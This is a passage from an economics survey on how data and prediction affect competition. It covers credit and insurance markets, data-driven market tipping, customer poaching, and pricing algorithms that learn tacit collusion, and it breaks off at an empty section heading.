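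A can always earn 25 on a good borrower by asking for 125, since B would lose money by asking for less. For A to be willing to ask for more, the chance that B doesn't undercut it must keep its average profit on a good borrower at 25. At 150, A would earn 50, so that chance must be 50%. B therefore makes no offer half the time and otherwise asks for between 125 and 150.

Per 100 applicants, the three cases come out like this:

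| Who can tell | Average repayment by good borrowers | Bad borrowers who get a loan | Lenders' profit | Good borrowers' surplus | Lost on bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lender | 125.00 | All | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Only A | 137.50 | Half | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both lenders | 100.00 | None | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |

A's prediction prevents half of the losses on bad loans, which is a real saving. But good borrowers pay more than they did when nobody could predict, and all of A's profit, 25 on each good borrower, is an information rent. Good borrowers get the gains back only when B can predict as well.

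The table counts a failed loan as money lost, as when a new shop goes under. If the borrower instead keeps the money, and we count that as a gain to consumers, total consumer surplus is 4,000 when neither lender can tell borrowers apart, 2,000 when one can, and 4,000 when both can. Consumer surplus follows the same pattern in the exponential market for tastes.

A's rent comes from the gap between its cost of lending to a good borrower, 100, and B's break-even price, 125, so it grows with the share of bad borrowers. If one applicant in ten defaults, B's break-even price is 111 and A earns 11 on each good borrower. If one in three defaults, B's break-even price is 150, so B makes no offers and A charges every good borrower the full 150. An information advantage is most valuable in the riskiest part of a market, where borrowers tend to have the fewest alternatives.

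This also strengthens the case for selling the information to only one lender. Knowing who will repay is worth 2,000 to a lender if no rival knows, but nothing if a rival does, because the lender then earns zero with or without the information.

### The winner's curse

When B does make an offer, it wins all the bad borrowers but only three quarters of the good ones. Out of 100 applicants, that is 60 good and 20 bad, so a quarter of its customers default, although only a fifth of all applicants would. This is the winner's curse, the loss a less informed seller makes because it wins the customers a better informed rival declined. If B set its price by the average applicant, it would lose money. It avoids this by asking for more than 125 and by making no offer half the time, which lets A charge more.

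In the street example, the seller without data cuts its price to keep its customers, but in lending it raises its price or withdraws, because the borrowers who come to it tend to be worse credit risks.

The winner's curse can arise even when lenders predict equally well. Broecker (1990), in *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition*, analyzed banks that each run their own imperfect test on every applicant. Suppose two lenders' tests are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently. Of the 100 applicants, 80 good and 20 bad, the first lender's test passes 64 good ones and 4 bad ones, so only 6% of those who pass would default. But the first lender is sure to win the ones among them who failed the second lender's test. That group has about 13 good borrowers and 3 bad ones, a default rate of 20%. This is the same rate as among all 100 applicants, so the lender knows no more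 about these customers than if it had never tested them.

Adding lenders gives bad applicants more chances to be approved. If a bad applicant has a 20% chance of passing one lender's test, the chance of passing at least one is 36% with two independent tests and 67% with five. In Broecker's model, the average quality of the people who get loans falls as the number of banks rises. Extra sellers protect consumers fairly reliably when sellers are predicting taste, but less so when they are predicting credit risk.

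Hauswald and Marquez (2003), in *Information Technology and Financial Services Competition*, separated two effects of better technology. It helps an informed lender get more out of its own information, which widens its lead over rivals and raises interest rates. It also makes information easier for rivals to obtain, which narrows the lead and lowers rates. In the loan example, the first effect raises the price from 125 to 137.50, and the second lowers it to 100.

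### Open banking

Some governments have tried to bring about the second change by law. Under open banking, customers can have their bank share their transaction data with another lender, often a fintech (a newer company that lends through an app or website). The aim is to let newcomers compete with the banks.

He, Huang and Zhou (2023), in *Open banking*, find that sharing a bank's data with a fintech helps borrowers if it evens out the lenders' ability to screen them, but that it can also put the fintech ahead. Suppose the fintech has better software than the bank but has lacked data, so at first neither lender can tell who will repay. If the bank's records let the fintech pick out the good borrowers while the bank still can't, the fintech takes A's place in the example and the bank takes B's. Good borrowers' repayments rise from 125 to 137.50, and bad borrowers get a loan half as often.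 Everyone who wants to borrow is worse off, although each lender has at least as much information as before.

Data sharing can leave all borrowers worse off even when lenders need their consent. Zhiguo He and colleagues point out that lenders draw conclusions from who signs up. If creditworthy borrowers are more willing to share their records, lenders treat a refusal as a sign of risk and offer worse terms to borrowers who would rather keep their data private.

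The effect of data sharing therefore depends on how much better one lender still predicts than its rivals afterward. Equal access to records narrows that gap only if the lenders can use them about equally well. That depends as much on data as on software and staff, which a law on data can't easily equalize.

### What card lenders know about their own customers

Nelson (2025), in *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market*, measured how much American card lenders earned from information their rivals lacked. The main data cover accounts at 17 to 19 lenders that together held about 90% of card balances. All lenders can see a borrower's credit score. But lenders typically don't tell the credit bureaus when a customer pays less than 30 days late or goes over the credit limit, so only the customer's own lender finds out.

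These are Nelson's figures for customers with good credit scores, from before a 2009 law restricted how lenders could respond:

| Customer's behavior | Share of accounts | Typical price change the next month | Balances written off over the next year | Lender's return over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 85% | 0 points | 4% | 9.80% |
| Went over the limit | 2% | +6.9 points | 9% | 10.47% |
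| Paid less than 30 days late | 7% | +15.5 points | 10% | 10.67% |

The prices are annual rates that include fees. Customers who paid late were more than twice as likely to have their debt written off, so some increase was fair compensation for risk, but lenders raised prices by more than the extra risk cost them. Nelson's explanation is that paying late also reveals that a customer isn't very sensitive to price. This private information therefore predicts both cost and willingness to pay, and lenders use it to charge for both.

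The extra return is under one percentage point, or a little over $40 a year on a typical balance. Among customers with weak credit scores, going over the limit barely changed the lender's return, and the lender lost money on those who paid late. Most of the lenders' market power came from other sources. Nelson estimates that opening a new account takes enough time and trouble to keep many borrowers with their current lender, and that markups for the typical borrower with a weak score were above 40%.

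The 2009 CARD Act largely stopped lenders from raising a borrower's rate in response to new information. Before the act, about half of all borrowing accounts had at least one such increase a year, and afterwards almost none did. Among accounts with similar credit scores, the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of interest rates shrank from about 7.5 percentage points to 5.

To work out who gained, Nelson modeled borrowers who can switch lenders at a cost and lenders that learn about their customers. Nelson fitted the model to the market before the act and then imposed the new limits. In the model, borrowers at every level of credit score gain. The one-time gain is about $600 per person for those with weak scores and more than $1,000 for the rest. Much of it comes out of lenders' profits, but some comes from the value borrowers place on protection against a rate rise if their finances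 get worse. That protection accounts for nearly all of the gain among people with the best scores.

Safe borrowers with weak scores lost, because lenders could not adjust prices later and so charged them the same price as risky borrowers. Over 30% of the safest of them were unwilling to pay the new price. Some left the market, which made the remaining pool riskier and raised the price further. Nearly everyone with a score around 580 faced a price close to 50% a year, although the riskiest had paid more before.

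The loan example helps explain why the overall result was positive. If only A can tell who will repay, banning the use of that information lowers good borrowers' repayments from 137.50 to 125. If both lenders can tell, the same ban raises them from 100 to 125. The act restricted the use of both private and shared information, since it also limited how much lenders could respond to changes in credit scores, which every lender can see. Before the act, a 10-point fall in a borrower's score raised the interest rate by about 0.30 percentage points, and afterwards by only 0.07. Nelson finds that the gains depended on lenders' high markups before the act, and that with lower markups they would have been smaller or become losses.

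These welfare figures come from the model, which deliberately leaves out the recession and the other new rules that affected the card market at about the same time. Because those events also affected borrowers, the figures can't be read directly from borrowers' actual outcomes.

### What one car insurer learned from its drivers

Card lenders collect information about their customers in the normal course of business, but car insurers have to ask for it. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied the first major program in the United States in which an insurer asked drivers for such data. New customers of a large insurer could plug a device into their car for up to six months. It recorded mileage, speed, hard braking and driving at night, and the insurer used the results to adjust the price at renewal. The insurer did not share the scores with its rivals. The data cover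 more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016, and include the prices that the insurer's main competitors would have quoted many of them.

The program worked as a prediction tool, because a driver's score still predicted accidents after the device came out of the car. It also changed behavior, as drivers who signed up had 30% fewer accidents while the device was installed.

Suppose a driver pays $380 for six months and every company expects the driver to cost $300. One insurer learns from its scores that the driver will cost only $210. Rivals can't see this and still quote $380. The insurer can offer $350, which saves the driver $30 and raises its own margin from $80 to $140. NBER's 2021 summary of the work, *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*, makes the same point, that the insurer can undercut its competitors on safe drivers while charging a higher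 markup over its true costs.

Jin and Vasserman estimated the program's effects by comparing the market with and without it. Consumers gained $11.60 per driver per year, the insurer gained $7.90 and its rivals lost $6.20, averaged over all drivers, including those who never signed up. The total gain was $13.30, or 1.7% of premiums. Without the safer driving, it would have been $4.80.

Consumers gained here even though only one seller had the information, unlike in the loan example. One reason is that the program created value by preventing accidents. Another is that the calculation assumes rivals' prices stayed fixed, whereas in the loan example most of the harm to good borrowers came from lender B's response to the winner's curse. The assumption seems reasonable for this program because the insurer had monitored only about 3% of the market and its rivals' customers were hardly any riskier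 than before. If one insurer held scores for half of all drivers, its rivals would have to raise their prices or stop competing for some customers.

The low take-up also protected people who refused monitoring. The average driver would need to expect a gain of $93 to accept the device, so many safe drivers stayed out. Refusal was therefore weak evidence of dangerous driving. If the safe drivers had all volunteered, insurers could have treated everyone else as dangerous, as with borrowers who don't sign up for open banking. The insurer also couldn't easily penalize refusal, because an unmonitored driver could go to another company. Jin and Vasserman calculate that its most profitable surcharge on these drivers was only 2.7%. Competition limited what it could charge unmonitored drivers, even though its rivals couldn't compete properly for the safe drivers it had identified.

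### Would sharing the scores have helped drivers?

In the loan example, giving B the same information as A lowers good borrowers' repayments from 137.50 to 100. But that example assumes the information already exists. An insurer has to pay for its scores, spending about $35 per monitored driver plus the discounts that persuade people to sign up. If competitors get the scores for free, they can win over the safe drivers at renewal, and the insurer has less reason to collect the scores.

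Jin and Vasserman simulated a rule that makes the insurer disclose its scores, and compared it with a case where the insurer keeps them and charges the most profitable prices it can. The dollar figures are changes per driver per year from the prices the insurer actually charged:

| | Scores private, most profitable prices | Scores shared with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | +$4.70 | +$2.20 |
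| The insurer | +$14.70 | +$2.80 |
| Its rivals | −$11.00 | −$2.10 |
| Discount for signing up | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Share of the market monitored | 4.4% | 3.4% |

At the insurer's actual prices, the discount for signing up was 4.6% and 3.0% of drivers were monitored. With shared scores, drivers keep more of the benefit of a good score, but fewer drivers get one.

Jin and Vasserman conclude that sharing would hurt consumers, and this is true if the alternative is an insurer that prices as profitably as it can. But compared with what the insurer actually did, sharing leaves consumers $2.20 better off. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the insurer would eventually have offered the much larger sign-up discount. The simulation also leaves out rivals' own monitoring programs, although by 2017 insurers with more than 60% of the industry's business offered one. Jin and Vasserman expect including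 them would change little, because so few drivers sign up.

One proposed compromise would work like a patent, with an insurer keeping its scores to itself for a short time and then having to share them. The right period would depend on how much the insurer needs to earn back and how quickly drivers would otherwise move to a company that doesn't know their score. The drivers in the study were slow to move, passing up an average of $284 a year by not switching to a cheaper competitor. That is about three times the amount that would have persuaded them to accept the monitoring device.

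## Does a data lead grow or fade?

In the lending and insurance examples, one seller knew more than its rivals, and the gap stayed the same size. But sellers get much of their data from their own customers, so a seller that wins customers this year may predict better next year. It can then make a better offer, win more customers and collect more data. Hagiu and Wright (2020) call this loop data-enabled learning in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*. Their example is Google Maps, whose traffic forecasts improve as more drivers use it.

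Rivals can catch up if the data feedback loop slows down, but if it never does, one seller could end up with the whole market, and there would be no competition to return the gains of better prediction to consumers.

### How much is a head start worth?

In Hagiu and Wright's model, two sellers compete for customers who all place the same value on a given product, so one seller wins every customer each year. A product's value is a basic amount plus an amount that grows with data from past customers until there is nothing left to learn.

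Suppose the product costs $100 a year to supply and is worth $150 without data. A year of data from the whole market adds $10 to its value, and further data add nothing. Buyers and sellers value a dollar next year at 90 cents today, so $1 every year from now on is worth $10 today.

An established seller has data that a newcomer lacks, which puts the newcomer $10 behind, but only for one year. The newcomer can still win the market if its basic product is at least $1 better, because it can sell at a loss in the first year and earn the money back later.

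The head start is worth more if learning is slow. If the same $10 gain from learning takes five years, at $2 a year, the newcomer's basic product has to be $2.63 better. If it takes ten years, the product has to be $4.14 better. The time a rival would need to catch up protects the established seller more than the amount of data it holds. A newcomer can also win with less data if it will eventually learn more from each customer.

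### When the market tips

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Competing with Big Data*. In their model, two sellers compete by taking turns investing in quality, and each earns money in proportion to its number of users, as a free search engine does from advertising. Improving quality costs less for the seller that had more users in the previous period, because it has more data about what users want.

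Suppose two search engines start with half the users each and consider only their current profit. With one convenient choice of costs in the model, each engine's most profitable investment raises its share by a quarter. Engine A goes first and rises from 50% to 62.5%. Engine B, now at 37.5%, wins back only 9.4 points, leaving A with 53% at the end of the round. After the next four rounds, A has 58%, 66%, 78% and 96%. Then A takes the rest, and B, with no users and no recent data, finds it too expensive to come back.

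If data had no effect on the cost of improving quality, A would win 25 points on each turn and B would win them all back, so the market would never tip. When data do affect that cost, Prüfer and Schottmüller show that one seller ends up dominant from almost any starting point, provided the sellers compete for long enough.

They also find that both sellers then have little reason to innovate. The loser knows that the leader could match any improvement at a lower cost, so it stops trying, and the leader can stop too. Consumers of a free service would notice stagnation rather than a higher price. The leader can also use its data to enter other markets where it is useful, and those markets may tip as well.

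The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that quality has no upper limit, so the leader can always learn more. Prüfer and Schottmüller accept that with a limit, the follower would catch up as long as it kept some customers, as in older models where manufacturers cut their costs through experience. The second is that sellers don't choose prices, so a follower can't offer a discount to win back users and their data.

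### Do the returns run out?

For many predictions, additional data should help less as a seller collects more. Suppose a seller wants to estimate its customers' average spending, and individual customers vary around that average by about $10. With records of 100 customers, the estimate will typically be wrong by about $1. With 10,000 customers the error is about 10 cents, and with a million it is about 1 cent. A rival with a hundredth of the data is at a serious disadvantage if it has records of 100 customers, but at hardly any if it has records of 10,000.

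This argument is weaker when the seller has to predict many rare things. A search engine may have seen one query a million times and another only twice, and more users would still help with the second.

Most of the evidence in this literature comes from search engines. McAfee and colleagues (2015, cited in Prüfer and Schottmüller) found that a search engine with more users improves faster and gets data on new queries sooner, and concluded that more data help even at the scale of the web. Schaefer and colleagues (2018, cited in Hagiu and Wright) found that search results improve with more data on earlier searches, and that information about the individual user is particularly valuable.

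Chiou and Tucker (2014) found no sign that searches became less accurate when search engines kept their records for less time. Prüfer and Schottmüller reply that the change at Yahoo made it harder to identify individual users but didn't reduce the total data on what people clicked, which drives their loop. That seems fair, though it also means the study provides little evidence for or against the loop. All of this work concerns the quality of search results, so it doesn't show how sellers and consumers split the gains.

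Technology can also change what a lead is worth. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, argue that new technologies make learning from customers much more powerful but don't guarantee lasting barriers against rivals. Their 2020 model suggests that a technology available to everybody can widen a lead as well as narrow it. General AI models could therefore do either, even though a small shop can rent one as easily as a large shop can.

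This happens when learning follows an S-shaped curve, with little improvement at first, then rapid improvement, then none. Suppose the first five years of data add nothing to the product's value, each of the next five years adds $2, and later years add nothing. One seller is two years ahead of the other. The last column shows how much better the follower's basic product must be for it to win:

| Leader's years of data | Follower's years of data | Value of the lead |
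|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | $1.02 |
| 5 | 3 | $1.40 |
| 8 | 6 | $1.23 |
| 10 | 8 | $0.58 |
| 12 | 10 | $0 |

A general AI model that replaces three years of data moves both sellers down the table. If neither had enough data to be useful, the lead becomes more valuable, because the leader will soon benefit from its extra data. If both were already improving, the lead shrinks, because the leader has less left to learn before its rival does. The effect therefore probably depends heavily on whether sellers already had workable predictions for the task, as with forecasting demand for bread, or nobody did.

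### Paying for the lead in advance

Even a lasting lead doesn't have to leave consumers worse off if sellers compete hard enough to get it. This could happen with the earlier product, which costs $100 a year and gains $10 in value from one year of data, if neither seller has data yet and their basic products are equally good.

Whichever seller wins the first year can charge $110 from then on, because the other seller's product is worth $10 less to customers and sells for no less than $100. That profit of $10 a year, starting next year, is worth $90 today, so both sellers are willing to lose up to $90 per customer in the first year. The price in that year falls to $10, and the winner makes no profit overall.

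Customers get the whole gain from the data in the first year. Afterward they pay $110 for something worth $160, which leaves them a surplus of $50, the same as if nobody had learned anything. Someone who looked at the market in its fifth year would see a dominant seller with a permanent markup, but could not tell from the price that the seller had already paid for that markup in the first year.

This works only if the sellers are closely matched. Suppose one seller's basic product is worth $1 a year more to customers. The weaker seller knows that any customers it won in the first year would switch to the better one in the second, so it doesn't make a loss-making offer. The better seller charges $101 in the first year and $111 after that. Its total profit is $100, compared with $10 if data played no role.

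Advance competition can also fail because prices have a floor at zero. Hagiu and Wright assume that supplying the product costs enough for prices to stay positive. If the service in the example cost nothing to supply, sellers would have to pay each customer $90 to use it in the first year. That would attract people who take the money and never use the service. If both sellers instead offer it for free, the winner keeps the $90. Many of the services that learn most from their users, such as search and maps, are already free.

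### Learning about one customer

In the cases above, each customer's data improve the product for everybody. But a seller can also learn from one customer's own history. Google's Nest thermostat, for example, learns when a household wants the heating on. Hagiu and Wright find that the same seller wins in either case, but earns less when it learns only from each customer's own history.

In the same example, if each year counts 90% as much as the year before, the totals per customer without any learning would be $500 of consumer surplus and, for the better seller, a profit of ten times its yearly edge.

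| Better seller's edge per year | Profit, learning across customers | Consumer surplus, learning across customers | Profit, learning about each customer | Consumer surplus, learning about each customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $590 | $0 | $590 |
| $0.50 | $50 | $545 | $5 | $590 |
| $1 | $100 | $500 | $10 | $590 |

When sellers learn only about individuals, customers in this example get the whole $90 however large the edge is, because a customer can switch to the other seller, which will learn their habits within a year. Switching therefore costs the customer $10 only once. With an edge of $0.50, the seller can charge only $1.50 a year above cost, after a first-year price of $91.50. When the seller learns from everybody, the rival learns almost nothing from one person switching, so it stays $10 behind permanently and the seller can charge $10.50 above cost every year.

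Customers have to look ahead for this to work. Hagiu and Wright show that if customers consider only this year's price, the outcome is the same as when sellers learn across customers. Both sellers must also be able to see how long a customer has been with each of them, and charge accordingly.

Many products learn in both ways, which gives customers a reason to choose the seller they expect others to choose. Hagiu and Wright think Google probably benefits from this in search, even though switching to Bing is free. A user who plans to stay with one search engine wants the one that will keep improving, which is the one other people use. If customers all expect each other to stay with the established seller, it can keep the market even when a newcomer would have served them all better.

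### What the seller does with the data

The loop depends on sellers with more data making customers better offers. *Data and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2024) examines when they do. Data make each customer more profitable, so the seller has more reason to attract customers (the mark-up effect). But data may also make it easier to take money from existing customers, which gives the seller a reason to offer them less (the surplus-extraction effect).

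If data only improve the product, the mark-up effect is the stronger one. Suppose they make a product worth $4 more to every customer. With straight-line demand and rivals' offers unchanged, the seller raises its price by $2 and customers keep the other $2.

A supermarket that sends personal coupons is different. Suppose shoppers pick one supermarket for everything, their values for each product are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the products cost nothing to supply. A supermarket with no rivals and no data charges 0.50. If it knows how much a shopper would pay for each of half the products, it can use coupons to keep sales of those products that it would otherwise lose by raising its list price. Its most profitable list price rises to 0.67, and consumer surplus per product falls from 0.125 to 0.056. De Cornière and Taylor show that data also lead a supermarket with rivals to make shoppers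 a worse offer.

In the coupon case, a supermarket with more data tends to lose customers, so its data lead shrinks. But a seller that uses data to improve its product gains customers and may end up as the only seller. As a result, De Cornière and Taylor point out, the data uses that are best for consumers now are the ones most likely to keep newcomers out later. Their framework doesn't cover the street example, where sellers use data to compete for each other's customers one by one.

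### Recognizing old customers

On the street, sellers could see where everybody lived, but in practice they often know only whether a new customer bought from a rival last time. Fudenberg and Tirole (2000), in *Customer Poaching and Brand Switching*, analyze what happens when sellers learn this from the first purchase and can use it to set prices for the second.

Suppose everyone on the street buys twice, and sellers A and B each start with half the customers. At the second purchase, each seller can charge its old customers one price and offer its rival's old customers another.

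Customers on the left half of the street bought from A. If A charges them *a* and B offers them *b*, those to the left of (1 + *b* − *a*)/2 stay with A. A's best price is therefore (1 + *b*)/2, as in the original model. B can win only the people between that point and the middle, a share of (*a* − *b*)/2, so its best price is *a*/2. Both conditions hold when *a* is 2/3 and *b* is 1/3. A keeps the customers up to 1/3 and loses those between 1/3 and 1/2. The same happens on the other half, so a third of all customers switch.

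Everybody pays less for the second purchase than the price of 1 they would pay if the sellers couldn't recognize them. But Fudenberg and Tirole find that the price of the first purchase rises by a third of the weight people put on the second, so it is 4/3 if both purchases count equally.

The price rises because customers look ahead. People in the middle of the street know that whichever shop they choose now, the other will try to poach them with a discount next time. If A cuts its first price and draws in more customers, more of them will be people who like B's product, so B won't have to offer as large a discount. This makes joining A less attractive. A price cut that would have won four customers wins only three, so both sellers have less reason to cut.

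These are the totals for both purchases together:

| | First price | Second price, old customers | Second price, poached customers | Profit per seller | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers can't recognize customers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.50 |
| They can, and customers look ahead | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 3.56 |
| They can, and customers don't look ahead | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 3.89 |

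Looking ahead protected the thermostat's customers, but here it takes away most of customers' gain. Those who stay with one seller pay 2 in total, the same as they would have paid without recognition. Only those who switch still gain, and they gain little because they end up with the product they like less.

A monopolist can also lose from recognizing its customers. In their survey *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition*, Fudenberg and Villas-Boas (2005) consider a monopolist that sells in two periods to customers whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without recognition, it charges 0.50 in each period and earns 0.50 in total. With recognition, and both periods counting equally, some customers put off buying because an early purchase reveals that they value the product highly. The seller has to cut its first price to 0.30. It then charges old customers 0.60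 and new ones 0.30, and earns 0.45 in total, while consumer surplus rises from 0.25 to 0.33. The seller would earn more if it could credibly promise to ignore what it learns.

Fudenberg and Tirole had American long-distance phone companies in mind. About 20% of households changed provider in 1994, and several companies then paid people to switch. AT&T stopped offering people $100 to switch in 1997, after finding that the customers it attracted tended to switch back and forth. Fudenberg and Tirole suspect that some of the most striking offers were mistakes. They also list reasons why companies may poach fewer customers than their model predicts, including the cost of switching and the winner's curse.

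Sellers can also limit poaching with long-term contracts, as mobile phone companies do. Fudenberg and Tirole find that sellers offer these contracts to their most loyal customers but don't lock in everyone, and that fewer people switch as a result.

The example assumes that the two sellers on the street are evenly matched, which may be its least realistic part when one of them has a data lead. Carroni (2016) points out in *Competitive Customer Poaching with Asymmetric Firms* that this assumption typically underlies the finding that consumers gain from prices based on purchase history.

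## Can pricing algorithms keep prices high without an agreement?

In the models so far, each seller charges whatever earns it the most given its rivals' current prices. The resulting price is the competitive price, and any price above it is supracompetitive. But most sellers face the same rivals week after week, and a seller may decide not to cut its price if it expects them to respond by cutting theirs. Keeping prices high in this way without an agreement is called tacit collusion. If it works perfectly, two sellers charge what a single owner of both would. On the street with uniform prices, that would cut consumer surplus from 1.75 to 0.25.

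### Why a seller might not undercut

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, and each earns a profit of 1 per period when both charge the monopoly price. Either could cut its price by a cent, win every customer and earn almost 2 that period. But if each seller lowers its price to cost forever once the other undercuts it, a seller that cuts its price gains almost 1 today and loses 1 in every later period.

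Whether a seller keeps to the monopoly price or undercuts it depends on the discount factor, which is what a dollar arriving one period from now is worth today. At a discount factor of *d*, a profit of 1 in every later period is worth *d*/(1 − *d*) today. This equals the one-time gain of 1 from undercutting when *d* is 0.5, so both sellers keep to the monopoly price if their discount factor is at least 0.5. With more sellers, each has a smaller share to lose and more customers to win, so the threshold rises to 0.67 with three sellers and 0.9 with ten.

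Most sellers would pass this test. A seller that reviews its prices every month and could earn 10% a year on its money elsewhere has a discount factor of 0.99. But the test shows only that high prices could last. The competitive price is stable too, because a seller gains nothing by charging more when it expects its rivals to charge cost. To collude, sellers have to reach a high price, notice when a rival undercuts it, and respond.

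### Forecasts make cheating more tempting

*Collusion by Algorithm* (Miklós-Thal and Tucker, 2019) examines how better demand forecasting affects tacit collusion. In its model, demand changes from period to period, and sellers can base their prices on a demand forecast as well as on their rivals' past prices.

Suppose the monopoly profit is 3 in good periods and 1 in bad ones, because good periods bring three times as many customers. Good and bad periods are equally likely, so the average is 2. Sellers without forecasts face the same choice as before, so the threshold is still 0.5.

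Now suppose both sellers know in advance whether the coming period will be good or bad. In a good period, each would earn 1.5 by sharing the market and 3 by undercutting, so a seller gains 1.5 by cheating. Punishment still costs the cheater an average of 1 per period, because later periods are equally likely to be good or bad. Collusion at the monopoly price therefore requires *d*/(1 − *d*) to be at least 1.5, so the discount factor *d* must be at least 0.6.

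Sellers with a discount factor between 0.5 and 0.6 can share the monopoly profit without forecasts but not with them. With forecasts, they can still collude partly by charging less in good periods, which reduces the gain from cheating. At a discount factor of 0.55, they have to cut the industry's good-period profit from 3 to 1.57. Both sellers would be better off if neither had forecasts, but they can't trust each other to ignore them.

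### Forecasts also help colluders choose their prices

In that example, the monopoly price is the same in good and bad periods, so a forecast doesn't help the sellers set it. Usually the best price changes with demand. Suppose production costs nothing, and at a price of *p* buyers want 3.46 − *p* units in good periods and 2 − *p* in bad ones. The monopoly price is then 1.73 in good periods and 1 in bad ones, and the profits are still 3 and 1. Without forecasts, colluders must choose one price for both. The best is 1.37, which earns 1.87 on average, instead of 2 with forecasts.

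The thresholds are still 0.5 and 0.6. These are the averages per period:

| Discount factor | Industry profit, no forecasts | Industry profit, forecasts | Consumer surplus, no forecasts | Consumer surplus, forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.55 | 1.87 | 1.29 | 1.20 | 2.39 |
| 0.65 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

In the middle row, forecasts double consumer surplus. To remove the temptation to cheat, the sellers charge only 0.54 in good periods, less than in bad ones. In the bottom row, the sellers are patient enough to keep colluding, and they use forecasts to take more from buyers.

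Fitting prices to demand doesn't always hurt consumers. Suppose buyers in bad periods want only 1 − *p* units. Colluders without forecasts would then charge 1.73 in every period and sell nothing in bad ones. With forecasts, they charge 0.50 in bad periods and 1.73 in good ones, so some buyers gain and nobody loses. Miklós-Thal and Tucker make this point in general terms in a later article, *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2024). Consumers gain from this effect where sellers without forecasts would set high prices, and lose where those sellers would set low ones.

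The thresholds rise with the number of sellers and with the gap between good and bad periods. With ten sellers, the same forecasts raise the threshold from 0.90 to 0.93. So the bottom row isn't necessarily the most realistic, even though most sellers that frequently adjust their prices have discount factors well above 0.6.

### When sellers can't see each other's prices

Colluders also need to know whether a rival has cheated. In many business-to-business markets, sellers negotiate with each buyer privately, so a seller that loses sales can't tell whether a rival undercut it or demand fell. *Reduced Demand Uncertainty and the Sustainability of Collusion* (O'Connor and Wilson, 2019) studies demand forecasts in this setting.

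Suppose two sellers face two possible setbacks each period, which are independent and each have a 50% chance of happening. Each setback takes away half of the usual customers, so nobody buys if both happen. The monopoly profit is 4 with no setback, 2 with one and 0 with both. A seller that sells nothing can't tell whether both setbacks happened or its rival undercut it. If it never responded, its rival could undercut it without being punished. So whenever a seller sells nothing, the two start a price war, in which both charge cost for a fixed number of periods. Even if neither undercuts the other, each period of high prices has a one-in-four chance of setting off a price war.

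With a discount factor of 0.7, a price war has to last six periods to deter cheating. Suppose AI lets both sellers predict one of the two setbacks. When they forecast that it won't happen, a seller with no sales knows that its rival cheated, and the threat of charging cost forever is enough to prevent cheating. The sellers need price wars only when they forecast the setback, and because cheating is less profitable then, three periods are enough. The present value of each seller's profit rises from 2.20 to 2.41. Buyers lose because price wars, the only times they pay a price equal to cost, are shorter.

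In O'Connor and Wilson's model, as in Miklós-Thal and Tucker's, forecasts also help a colluding seller choose when to undercut the others, so better forecasts can make collusion either possible or impossible. In O'Connor and Wilson's calculations with linear demand, consumers gain most when forecasts remove much more uncertainty than they leave. If sellers collude at the monopoly price both before and after forecasts improve, profits rise and consumer surplus falls.

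### Rules that copy a rival's price

Some pricing software follows a rule, such as "match the lowest competitor" or "stay a dollar below", without predicting anything. Such rules can produce odd results. Miklós-Thal and Tucker mention a book about flies that reached $23 million on Amazon because a seller's software kept setting its price slightly above other sellers' prices.

Pricing software can also remove the reason to compete on price. If one seller's software matches every price cut at once, the other seller can't win customers by cutting its price, even if it cares only about immediate profit.

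Miklós-Thal, Tucker and Egor Kudriavtcev tested this on MBA students specializing in pricing. Each student managed one of three sellers in a simulated market for two weeks, without knowing who managed the other two. In one market, the students had to type in every price. In another, run at the same time, they could also use rules that matched, undercut or exceeded the lowest or highest rival price, within limits they chose.

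Average prices were above the competitive level in both markets, but they were higher where students could use pricing rules, and the difference grew in the second week. The most popular rule was to match the lowest price, followed by undercutting it. If all three sellers had undercut each other, prices would have collapsed. Students prevented this by setting minimum prices and by combining rules so that rivals would follow both cuts and increases. About 35% of sellers set prices by hand even when they could use rules.

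The experiment was small, but it suggests that software that follows rivals' prices is more worrying than software that forecasts demand. But people in the experiment still chose the strategy, and whether software can arrive at high prices by itself is a harder question.

### Algorithms that learn by trial and error

The best-known evidence that pricing algorithms can keep prices high without an agreement comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), who let two simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a score for each possible action in each situation. Here, the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, and the action is the program's next price.

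After each period, the program moves the score of the price it chose toward the profit it earned plus the discounted value of the best score in the new situation. Suppose the old score is 5.00, the profit is 0.30, the best score in the new situation is 5.20 and the discount factor is 0.95. The target is 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20 = 5.24. If the program moves 15% of the way there, the new score is about 5.04. Usually the program picks the price with the highest score, but sometimes it picks one at random to test it. It does this less often over time.

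Nearly all the later experiments use the same market or a variant of it. Each seller's cost is 1 and the two products are slightly different, so the competitive price is 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.92. If both sellers charged that price, each would earn 0.34 per potential customer, compared with 0.22 at the competitive price, and consumer surplus per potential customer would fall from 0.72 to 0.33.

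Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by the share of the possible extra profit that the sellers obtain, so the competitive outcome scores 0% and the monopoly outcome 100%. With a competitive profit of 0.22 and a monopoly profit of 0.34, a profit of 0.28 scores about 50%. The programs reached prices above the competitive level without communicating or being instructed to cooperate.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since two badly designed programs could both charge too much by mistake. So the researchers also looked at what happened when one program cut its price. The other responded with low prices, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, calls this pattern the signature of tacit collusion. The temporary low prices are a milder version of the threat to price at cost forever.

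### Would real sellers use such programs?

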